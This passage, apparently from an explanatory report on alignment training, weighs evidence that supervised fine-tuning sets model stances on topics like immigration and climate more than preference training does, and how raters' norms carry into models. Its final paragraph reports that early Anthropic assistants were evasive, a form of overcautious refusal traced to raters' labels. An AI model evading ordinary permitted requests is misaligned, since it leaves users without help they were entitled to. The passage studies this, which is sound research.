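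Supervised fine-tuning largely set the models' stances. When a small Llama model was fine-tuned on WildChat conversations, its probability of giving a neutral answer on immigration rose by 0.38, mostly in the first tenth of training. The WildChat answers came from an earlier OpenAI model and were mostly neutral, so the Llama model learned its stance from another model rather than from raters.

Preference training on HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback, a dataset of AI feedback, usually changed stances much less. The paper describes the change as minimal or absent, which understates it for some topics. On climate change, training on UltraFeedback raised the probability of a supportive answer by 0.20 with one method and 0.27 with another.

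Bhatia and colleagues attribute the small effect mainly to the data, because the chosen and rejected responses in most pairs took similar stances and differed in length, tone or style. When the researchers created pairs with opposite stances, a method that trains on the pairs without a reward model raised support on immigration by 0.53. PPO, the usual method with a reward model, still changed almost nothing at its standard setting. It produced larger shifts when the researchers weakened the penalty for moving away from the starting model, as expected from the formula with β.

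Raters' views on immigration are therefore unlikely to influence a model if the pairs they label rarely differ on immigration. Their preferences about length or tone are more likely to influence it, because ordinary pairs often differ in length and tone. This point about length and tone is an inference, since Bhatia and colleagues measured only stances. The results also suggest that developers worried about raters' discretion should look at the people or models that write the example answers for supervised fine-tuning, and at the instructions they follow.

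### How far small models can settle the question

The language models in both studies had 3 to 8 billion parameters, and those in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* date from 2023 and 2024. Larger models may respond differently to preference training, and commercial developers use different data, more rounds of training and penalties of unknown strength. One sign that the pattern extends beyond these models is a 2026 blog post by Engels and others, cited by Bhatia and colleagues, which found that supervised fine-tuning also drives the safety properties of Google's Gemini.

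Neither study isolated the effect of the borderline labels. To do that, a developer could train two copies of a model on the same pairs, reverse the labels for one copy only where the guideline doesn't decide, and compare what the two copies write. Without such a test, we can't rule out that the model learns raters' norms mainly from pairs that the guideline does settle, or that those norms cancel out across many raters.

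*Constitutional AI* traces the evasiveness of Anthropic's early assistants to raters' labels, which is some evidence that raters' norms carry past the reward model into the assistant itself. The paper gives this explanation after the fact, without a controlled comparison, but it fits the other evidence because raters in the harmlessness task repeatedly saw the difference between refusing and answering.
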